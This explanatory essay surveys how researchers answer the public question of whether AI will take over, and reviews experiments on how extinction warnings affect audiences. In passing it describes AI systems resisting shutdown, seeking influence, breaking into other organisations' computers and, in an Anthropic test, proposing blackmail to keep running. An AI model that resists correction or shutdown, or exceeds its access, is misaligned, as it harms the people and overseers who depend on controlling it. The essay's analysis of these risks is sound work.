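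Two experts can seem to disagree when they are discussing different dangers. In 2018 Arizona State University invited two of its scholars to debate AI for ASU Now's *The pros and cons of AI*. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thought the idea that AI threatened humankind was far-fetched. Miles Brundage, who spoke for the worried side, discussed faked videos, personalised scam emails and terrorists' use of drones. Kambhampati could have agreed with all of that, and he did say that AI, like fire, was both a tool and a weapon.

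The confusion can make an honest speaker seem evasive. Suppose a sceptic argues that no machine would decide to kill everyone, and the researcher answers by talking about engineered viruses. The sceptic may think she has changed the subject to avoid losing the argument. But if he then says that viruses are beside the point, he may seem to deny that terrorists could use AI. Both could avoid most of these misunderstandings by saying each time whether the AI itself or people using it would be doing the harm.

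### Is the warning an advertisement?

In his resignation post, Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks a warning can be sincere and still help sell the product. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that investors who have put enormous sums into AI need to believe it is enormously powerful, and that warnings of human extinction support that belief. Such warnings also make it easier to believe that AI can handle routine work such as email.

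Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group, Google Brain, suggested two further motives at a conference in New Delhi. According to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), he said that frightening talk brings publicity and helps companies persuade governments to restrict the free models that compete with theirs. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour writes that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also argues that such stories impress investors, and considers the companies themselves the greater threat.

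If the warnings are meant as advertising, they may not work. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that politicians responded to the warnings of September 2026 by calling for hearings and pauses, when both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to grow quickly before selling shares to the public. But the people who speak out can benefit even if their former employers don't, through podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Sceptics have interests too. Ng's company teaches people to use AI, and fewer people might sign up if they believed AI would soon kill them.

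Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky answer the suspicion in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for their book. They argue that nobody can work out how a very intelligent machine would behave from an executive's motives. They add that researchers with nothing to sell were giving the same warning years before the AI companies existed, and that the companies often play the danger down. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By their account, when he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and several other concerns, but left out that threat.

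At the Princeton lecture, an audience member asked why AI seemed to be the only industry whose people were afraid of their own innovations. Narayanan gave two reasons. The first was that some regulation would protect established companies from newcomers, whether or not anyone intended this. The second was that many people choose to work on AI because they already think it could bring about utopia or dystopia, and he added that they might be right.

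This second explanation is less cynical than the advertising theory, but it also makes the warnings weaker evidence. If a company mostly attracts people who already believe that AI could end the world, we learn little from hearing that many of its staff believe it, though they may all be sincere. Coxon's warning is good evidence of what people at these companies think, but a listener still needs to hear their reasons.

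The psychologist Gary Marcus accepts that the insiders believe what they say, though he thinks years of such talk have made AI companies richer and more powerful. He mainly objects to the argument itself in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026). He writes that even if a machine were superintelligent and wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how it would kill literally everyone, and he has never seen a convincing account. This objection is more useful than the one about motives because its merit doesn't depend on who gives the warning.

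### Calling a takeover far-fetched

Researchers who think a takeover very unlikely often say so and then turn to harms they consider more pressing. Kaplan told his audience that talk of robots rising up was "stupid" and left no room for discussing the real issues, such as how to make machines respect social conventions. His example was whether a self-driving car may take a parking space that someone else is waiting for. Kambhampati thought that talk of a threat to humankind distracted people from biased data, privacy and unemployment. In *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, a 2016 interview in Scientific American, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni called many of the fears overblown and turned to jobs, weapons and discrimination by banks' lending software.

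One advantage of this answer is that people can act on these harms now, and another is that it directs attention to the people responsible. On NPR, Dekeyser objected that stories about rogue AI lead people to overlook the company that built it, and Ng warned that businesses have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it". He compared AI to a hammer, which nobody blames for a dent in the wall. It is harder to judge from examples like these whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but experimenters have since tested that claim.

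The answer often gives the listener no reason to believe it. Michael Kaufman, another member of Kaplan's audience, complained that Kaplan had only said that Hawking and Elon Musk weren't AI experts, and asked why superintelligence wouldn't be a threat over the next hundred years. Kaplan answered that the programs that had won at chess, "Jeopardy!" and Go all worked differently, so their victories did not add up to progress towards general intelligence. He compared them to kitchen gadgets that someone outside the kitchen might mistake for a mechanical chef. When Kaufman pressed him about the longer term, Kaplan said he couldn't tell what would happen in 200 years.

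Kaplan, Kambhampati and Etzioni gave these answers between 2016 and 2018 and may have changed their minds since. Parts of the case have dated. Kaplan's gadgets each did one job, but in 2025 Narayanan and Mitchell, also sceptics, described AI systems that do many different things. Etzioni noted that no program could score above 60% on a multiple-choice science test for 13- and 14-year-olds. Less than ten years later, Narayanan and Mitchell were discussing systems that had passed the bar exam, though they pointed out that a lawyer's job involves much more than answering exam questions.

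Etzioni's position was also milder than his conclusion sounded. He said it was "absolutely" possible that AI would eventually doom humanity, perhaps over a thousand years. He complained that people who warned about this always included a word such as "eventually" or "could", but that the word was lost by the time the warning reached the public. An audience may likewise hear a sceptic's "not for decades" as "never".

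Narayanan's version of this answer, often called the "normal technology" view, depends less on AI being weak. He told the Princeton audience that software changes little until industries, laws and habits adapt to it, which takes decades. That would give people time to notice and correct problems. This is a good argument about how quickly AI will change hospitals or law firms, but AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026 without any such adaptation.

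Ng gave much the same answer after those break-ins, which he called "engineering problems to be solved". So this type of answer has persisted even though AI systems are no longer as limited as those that first made it plausible. Some of the older arguments for it have not lasted.

### Keeping the danger but correcting the picture

Hawking gave the best-known version of this answer when he contrasted competence with malice. Other speakers have also begun by dismissing the fear of malicious machines. In a 2018 conversation with Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris set aside "a cartoon fear" of armies of malicious robots, and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody sensible expected computer chips to spontaneously develop a wish to be unpleasant.

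The correction helps because people who know that machines don't hate anybody may conclude that there is nothing to worry about. The anthill example shows why this doesn't follow. People also learn to ask what goal a system has and who checked it, which is more useful than asking whether the system is good or evil.

But Hawking's comparison assumes that AI will be as far above people as a dam builder is above ants. Anyone who doubts this, as Kaplan did, will understand the story but still not be worried. The comparison also doesn't show how likely the danger is.

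In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer skluug raises a different objection, that the correction is partly wrong about the film. Skynet, the computer in "The Terminator", doesn't hate people. In the first film it decides that all humans are a threat, and in the second it fights back after its operators panic and try to switch it off. This is close to the shutdown argument. If a speaker says that the danger is nothing like "Terminator" and then describes a machine that kills people to avoid being switched off, the audience may wonder whether they misunderstood her or she is hiding something.

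### Accepting the comparison with "Terminator"

By April 2022, skluug had proposed answering Yglesias's question with "Yes. That is for real." In an essay that opens by admitting to no relevant expertise, skluug argued that the time travel in *The Terminator* is nonsense, but that the rest of the story relies on two ideas that also underlie the serious worry. People may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Yglesias liked the essay enough to take up the case in his newsletter, Slow Boring, in *The case for Terminator analogies*.

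Yglesias's main point was that few people will read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (he admitted to having only skimmed it), but millions have seen the *Terminator* films. He suggested telling people that researchers worry about the part that happens off screen, when a system meant to defend the country decides that humanity is the threat, and not about androids with shotguns. He also thought the films were realistic about politics. The heroine of the second film destroys the company whose work would lead to Skynet, but in the third she turns out to have only delayed the disaster. Rival armies want such systems, so sabotaging one project, or banning the research in one country, wouldn't stop the others.

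For skluug, this answer is also more honest. The essay suggests that speakers who reject the comparison often do so because "Terminator" sounds silly and they don't want to sound silly too. But people find the film silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity in it, and a speaker who fears that can't avoid saying so for long.

The essay also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who credits two asteroid films, "Deep Impact" and "Armageddon", with helping to win political support for protecting the Earth from asteroids. However, people had also just seen news coverage of a comet hitting Jupiter, so the films weren't the only cause. Ord doubted that the same approach would work for other catastrophic risks.

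A serious weakness of the comparison with "Terminator" is that the film shows only one kind of disaster. It shows little of the slower ways of losing control, such as becoming too dependent on AI systems to switch them off. It is closer to a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems seek influence. The journalist Dylan Matthews had drawn partly on Christiano's scenarios to argue in Vox that an AI catastrophe would be "creepier" than "Terminator". Matthews took "influence" to mean influence over people, but Christiano explained that he also meant control of the military. In a comment on skluug's essay, someone who appears to be Matthews conceded that he hadn't seen the film for a while and promised to be clearer about "influence" in future.

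The film may also suggest too simple a remedy. Skynet could start a nuclear war because the government had given it control of the weapons, so viewers might conclude that keeping AI away from missiles is enough to keep people safe. The human resistance also has a fighting chance, presumably because the plot needs one, whereas many people who worry about superintelligence expect that humans would have no such chance.

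Yglesias was writing before ChatGPT and wasn't sure that raising public awareness mattered much. Some insiders have since accepted the comparison with "Terminator". In September 2026 Coxon told CBS News that the danger "doesn't look that different" from the film. AI agents had broken into real computers by then, which probably helps, because a speaker can now mention the film and then cite a real case from the news.

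### Starting from the listener's own worry

A researcher can also begin with something the listener already cares about, such as her job. When somebody asked Hawking about technological unemployment, he answered the question without steering the conversation back to superintelligence. He said that everyone could live in luxury if people shared the wealth that machines produce, but most people could end up "miserably poor" if the machines' owners successfully opposed sharing it. He thought the trend was towards the second outcome.

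This approach fits the survey finding that people worry more often about jobs, lost skills and false information than about a takeover. It also allows for the possibility that someone who asks about robots is worried about jobs and wants to know, for example, whether to let her son train as an accountant.

The Princeton lecture shows how such a worry can lead towards loss of control without anyone seizing power. An audience member asked about becoming dependent on AI, and Narayanan described pilots who have to take over suddenly from an autopilot and are confused for a moment. He added that, over a longer period, people might lose the skills they need to be experts at all. Melanie Mitchell, who studies both human and artificial intelligence, pointed out that people keep their hands on the wheel of a bad self-driving car but relax as the car improves, so they are less prepared when it makes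 a mistake.

A speaker who starts with a familiar worry may never reach the danger she has in mind, or may skip the steps that connect them. Coxon's light bulb is easy to picture, but a listener needs to hear what connects a household that can't turn on a lamp to the end of humanity. The speaker can also seem evasive. If a man asks whether AI will kill his grandchildren and the researcher talks about accountancy, he may reasonably suspect that the researcher thinks it will and doesn't want to say so.

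### Giving odds or admitting ignorance

A percentage at least sounds like a direct answer. In a BBC "Newsnight" interview described in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton about Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called it "not unreasonable", and Derbyshire replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

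Her reaction shows the appeal of giving a number, which can make people grasp at once that a serious person is very worried. But similar numbers can give very different impressions. Soares and Yudkowsky quote Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, as saying in 2023 that she had to stay an optimist and so would guess "maybe, like, 15 percent". Khan's optimistic guess was higher than at least the lower limit of the figure that stunned the television presenter.

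Big Technology objects that the risk is "completely unquantifiable" and that putting a percentage on it makes guesswork look like mathematics. Speakers can answer, as Katja Grace does, that decisions about AI rest on guesses anyway. They can add that a rough number shows how worried they are more clearly than "some risk" does, though they should still say that the number is a guess.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved away from giving a single percentage for the risk from AI. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* reports that Anderson Cooper of CNN asked him in September 2026 for the percentage chance that AI would kill all humans. Amodei said he used to give such figures because it was easy, but "a 10% chance" now sounded to him like a roll of the dice. He preferred to say that the risk would be very low if companies and governments took the right path, and could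 be higher than 10% if they took the wrong one.

Two researchers can give Cooper the same estimate of the risk while disagreeing about whether precautions would reduce it. Suppose one thinks there is an even chance that the world will take proper precautions, and puts the risk at 2% if it does and 18% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is the average of the two, 10%. A colleague who thinks precautions would make no difference, and so would be a waste of money, might also say 10%.

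But Amodei gave no figures for his two paths, so viewers couldn't tell how much he thought was at stake. This kind of answer can also easily become an argument for the speaker's own policy. Amodei had published a plan for the industry that day, and he said that on the right path companies work together, much as his plan proposed. He added that going too slowly would also be very dangerous, because the wrong people would then control the technology.

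Hawking treated uncertainty more simply. When a graduate asked whether he was warning about current AI or the distant future, he said the distant future, and advised people not to trust anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetime. He still thought researchers should start work on the problem at once, since it might take decades to solve. He explained what nobody knows and why the problem matters anyway, but not how worried people should be.

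### One question, answered in five ways

Suppose a woman at a public library asks a visiting researcher, "Will AI take over?" A researcher who thinks this is far-fetched might say, "I don't expect so. I'm more concerned about how companies use AI now, for instance to decide who gets a mortgage." She learns that someone who knows the subject isn't alarmed, and hears about a problem she could raise with her bank. But she doesn't learn why the researcher is so confident, or whether the answer covers the next five years or the next fifty.

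To correct the picture, a researcher could answer, "It might, but not out of hatred. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal could push people aside, as a builder floods an anthill, and it would have a reason to stop us from switching it off." Unlike the first answer, this explains why an AI might harm people, but the listener would still have to ask how likely that is and how a computer program would get that much power.

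An answer that starts from the film would be, "Something like 'Terminator' could happen, without the time travel. Researchers worry about the part in the second film where the operators try to switch Skynet off and it fights back." If she has seen the film, she understands the shutdown argument in a few seconds. But she hears nothing about slower ways of losing control, and she may later remember only the robots.

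Another researcher might first ask why she wants to know. If she says that software now chooses whom her company interviews for jobs, he could say, "Then you've seen a small version of the problem. If the software works well, people stop checking it, and one day nobody remembers how to do the job without it." This explains how people can lose control without AI rebelling, using an example she understands better than he does. But it leaves out some researchers' fear that AI systems would actively resist people, which may have been what she was asking about.

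A researcher who prefers to state the odds could say, "Nobody knows. In a survey from December 2024, published in September 2026, about half of the AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. But those were guesses, and a lot depends on what governments and companies do." A listener learns that many experts take the danger seriously and are unsure about it. She doesn't learn how it would happen, and she may repeat the 10% to her friends as if someone had measured it.

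Researchers can easily combine these answers. The anthill analogy and the odds take about four sentences, and together they cover how a takeover might happen and how uncertain it is. The researcher who finds a takeover far-fetched could add a reason and a time span just as briefly. If the woman then asks, "But couldn't you just unplug it?", the researcher at least knows which part to explain next.

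## What hearing about the risk does to an audience

People who read or hear a warning about human extinction tend to rate the danger higher right afterwards. In the largest experiments so far, the warnings didn't reliably make people less worried about the harm AI already does. Most of the other studies had no comparison group, and researchers have rarely checked whether the effect lasts.

### The claim that extinction talk distracts people

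Some critics want experts to stop warning about extinction. A 2023 editorial in Nature was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It also called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial.

Critics argue that warnings about a future AI ending humanity take attention away from the harm existing AI does. Newspapers have limited space, and parliamentary committees can hear only so many witnesses. The end of humanity makes a more exciting story than a bank whose software unfairly turns down loan applicants, so it gets the coverage. As a result, the critics say, AI companies face fewer questions about the products they already sell.

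An arts and humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a milder version of this claim. The scholar said that writers such as Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tell "wonderful stories" about superintelligence, which makes it easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

Part of this argument is about ordinary people. If the critics are right, someone who has just read about extinction should care less about biased software than someone who hasn't.

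### The Zurich experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how hearing about the risk affects people. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran them in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The participants were American, except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for gender and political views.

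Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the items from real news in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

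In the first experiment, people then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The third used all three ratings. The table shows how much the ratings of people who had read about existential risks differed from those of the control group.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
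| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made an existential catastrophe seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Five of the six figures for immediate harms are positive, though the critics would expect them to be negative. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and testing that many will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, only one of those six figures clearly differed from zero, the 0.18 in the first study.

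The drop of 0.42 in the second study is the best evidence for distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction, so it would be wrong to ignore it. But the third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one from each category, found no such drop.

In the third study, people in all four groups also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. They expected both kinds of harm to have about equally large impacts, which is surprising because existential harm would mean the end of humanity. Perhaps they judged each harm against others of its own kind.

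Because Hoes and Gilardi assigned people at random, the headlines almost certainly caused the rise in concern about existential risk. The experiments are less conclusive about distraction because the ratings didn't require participants to choose between risks. A participant could give both biased software and extinction an eight out of ten, whereas a newspaper editor has to leave something out. People in the first two studies also ranked outcomes, which is closer to an editor's choice, but in the published article Hoes and Gilardi judge the distraction claim by the ratings. Reading five headlines in a few minutes also may not have the same effect as a year of alarming news.

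### Attention in the press and in government

Critics can accept these results and still argue that governments have been distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that the Zurich experiments count against a simple version of the claim that individuals are distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, regulation and institutions' choice of experts to consult. When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

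AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated decisions, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that official attention did shift. It points out that neither an American government document from 2016 nor a European Commission one from 2021 listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the words of an open letter about extinction.

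This shows that officials took up a new worry, but not that they dropped another. To show distraction, AlgorithmWatch would need evidence that officials then spent less time or money on, say, discriminatory software than they otherwise would have. Such evidence is hard to get because nobody can observe what the Commission would have done without the letter. Still, some politicians have taken the possibility of distraction seriously. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

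### American and Dutch audiences before and after a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory campaigns to make the public more aware of threats to human survival. In December 2022 its researcher Alexia Georgiadis tested whether news articles and videos about AI raise that awareness. The Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys, each of 50 American or Dutch people recruited through Prolific. Each person answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video.

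Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years, in order of probability. Before reading the article or watching the video, only about 7% mentioned AI.

Afterwards, an average of 40% of people added AI to their list or moved it higher. The share ranged from 26% to 64%, depending on what they had read or watched. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did, and women's estimates rose more than men's.

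These figures probably overstate the effect of the articles and videos. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction, and is then asked what could cause extinction, knows what the researcher has in mind. The first round of questions had also asked everyone for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, which alone could have led some people to put AI on their second list. A control group that watched something unrelated between the two rounds would have shown how many. The Observatory also counted people who became more worried but treated those who became less worried as unaffected, so the 40% is not a net change. The average estimates do reflect changes in both directions.

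In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven articles and videos. The share who added AI or moved it up was highest for a piece from The Economist, at 52%, and lowest for the two from Fox News, at around 30%. Participants trusted Fox News less than the other outlets, and the Observatory suggests that trusted sources are more persuasive. But 50 people saw each item, so the gap is about 11 people, and the pieces differed in much more than their publisher.

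The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 11 percentage points after a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, but by only about 4 after another Time article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy. Trust in Time can't easily explain that difference, so the argument, the writing or the author may have mattered more than the outlet.

### The Harvard book talk

The study of Nate Soares's talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 followed a real audience. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares ran the survey together, so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

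Of the 89 people matched across both surveys, about half worked outside universities, split almost evenly between scientific and other fields. Another 13 were retired, and only four were undergraduates. They were already far more worried than the public, and the talk raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from about 50% to about 70%.

The jump in the median makes the change sound larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. The share who felt very or completely confident in their answer rose from 17% to 28%.

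People who knew less about the subject moved more.

| How much they had heard before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts probably changed their estimates little because they had heard the arguments before. All these groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs as anyone else. Kestin and Soares suggest that the objections may have meant more to people who knew the field, but only two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone who arrived thinking she knew a moderate amount could have decided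 during the talk that she had known only a little.

Without a control group, it's unclear what changed people's estimates. It could have been Soares's arguments, Kestin's questions or an hour in a room full of worried people. Some may have raised their estimates because that seemed to be the point of the evening, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the results would overstate the talk's effect. Kestin and Soares interpret the extra confidence as a sign that people had really changed their minds, but a good speaker can also make an audience more confident of something false.

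The audience chose to attend, which also limits what a lecturer can learn from this. The 15 newcomers shifted most, but newcomers sent by their employers may react quite differently. Kestin and Soares could have measured the effect of the talk by assigning seats by lottery and also surveying the people who didn't get one.

### Comparing different messages

Studies of a single talk or article do little to help campaigners decide which warning to give. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the people who try to explain AI safety to the public as "largely guessing".

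Many people who warn about AI risk judge their work by the size of their audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a video by Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety. The video covered a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot raised the idea of blackmailing someone to keep itself running. Few people watched until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. The view count shows what people click on, but not what they believed after watching.

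The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, compared messages more systematically in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). It wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, although they came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

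Trippenbach and colleagues think that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. But the survey didn't test those explanations. It measured only which messages people preferred, so a message can rank last and still persuade someone who reads it on its own. The result also depends heavily on the wording of the three sentences used for each theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist, lowered the score for mental health, and three different warnings about extinction might have done better.

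In the summer of 2026, the American research company Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who gave their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script, in late July, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

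For the second round, in August, Engagious dropped the three executives from its script and added the story of the AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them. Engagious also acknowledged in the new script that the danger sounds like Hollywood science fiction, and participants began to mention "The Terminator", "2001" and episodes of "Star Trek".

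This partly fits the Seismic result, because both audiences responded better to something concrete. But Trippenbach and colleagues took their result as a reason to avoid the subject of extinction, while Engagious found a way to make conservatives take it seriously. Timing may explain the difference, since campaigners had no break-in to describe in October 2025.

However, Engagious changed several parts of the script at once, including replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The executives' disappearance, the break-in, the remark about Hollywood or three more weeks of news could have helped. Focus groups are good for learning how people react to an argument and why, but they can't establish which change helped. In any case, participants in the first round had supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

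Two smaller studies also found that explicit warnings can change people's views quickly. Noah C. Wilson had people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, and 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. In the experiment on human-like language, Hou and colleagues gave 97 people warnings of disaster, and this group became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Neither result comes from a comparison with people who read something else.

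### Whether the effect lasts

None of these studies followed up with its audience months later. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but a large recent study of persuasion on other subjects suggests that they persist less.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed a topic in writing with either a skilled human persuader or an AI system. Immediately afterwards, the human persuaders had shifted attitudes by 7.3 percentage points and the AI by 12.9. When the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

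If the effect of a warning faded as quickly as the human persuaders' effect did, the Observatory's 6.8-point rise in the estimated chance of extinction would shrink to about 0.4 points. An article about the end of the world may be more memorable than an ordinary debate. Vael Gates's conversations with AI researchers, described earlier, seem to have stayed with many of them for months, but those were long discussions with specialists, and the effect was self-reported.

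Repeated warnings may have a more lasting effect than any single talk. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports on a series of surveys that asked Americans on Prolific to name three possible causes of human extinction. The share who named AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in the latest survey, after the break-ins of summer 2026.

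With about 300 people in each survey, a rise from 24% to 34% is unlikely to be due to chance. But Prolific's users aren't typical of the country, and the Observatory says the 34% isn't very meaningful on its own. The trend also doesn't show whether warnings caused the rise. People may have named AI because experts kept talking about extinction, because AI agents had attacked real companies, or because they now use a chatbot every day and are impressed by it. Even in the latest survey, about two-thirds of people asked specifically about extinction didn't mention AI.

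### Which answers to the takeover question researchers have tested

The previous section described several ways to answer someone who asks whether AI will take over. Researchers have tested some parts of these answers, but apparently not any of the answers as a whole.

Starting with the listener's own worry is the approach with the most support. In the Seismic survey, messages about jobs and children did better than those about extinction, and Engagious's script covered present problems before catastrophe. But Engagious didn't test the same script in the opposite order, so its results don't show that the order helped.

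Accepting the comparison with films has been only partly tested, because the Engagious script that admitted the likeness to science fiction also introduced the break-in. None of these studies compared an answer that gives odds with one that admits ignorance. The Observatory and the Harvard survey used percentages to measure people's views, not to persuade them.

The effect of calling a takeover far-fetched is also untested. The closest test used an optimistic script that Engagious wrote to oppose the warnings, and participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. That result may not apply to a speaker who doubts a takeover without making such promises.

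The studies also didn't test Hawking's correction, that the danger is competence and not malice. A survey by Rethink Priorities suggests it may not address most people's doubts. In the survey, 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons of those who didn't. The most common was that other problems matter more, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Only 8.8% said that people would keep AI under control, and 5% that AI couldn't do harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or independent enough. The anthill story might help with that last group, but it doesn't address the view that other problems, such as climate change, are more urgent.

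A proper test would be fairly simple. Researchers could record one speaker giving each answer in about a minute, randomly assign viewers to watch one of the recordings or a minute on another subject, and question them that day and again six months later. They would also have to decide what counts as a good result. Nearly all the studies so far measured whether people became more worried, which is useful to a campaigner. A teacher might prefer to know whether viewers could explain why a machine that doesn't hate anyone might still resist being switched off, and whether they remembered that nobody knows how likely that is.
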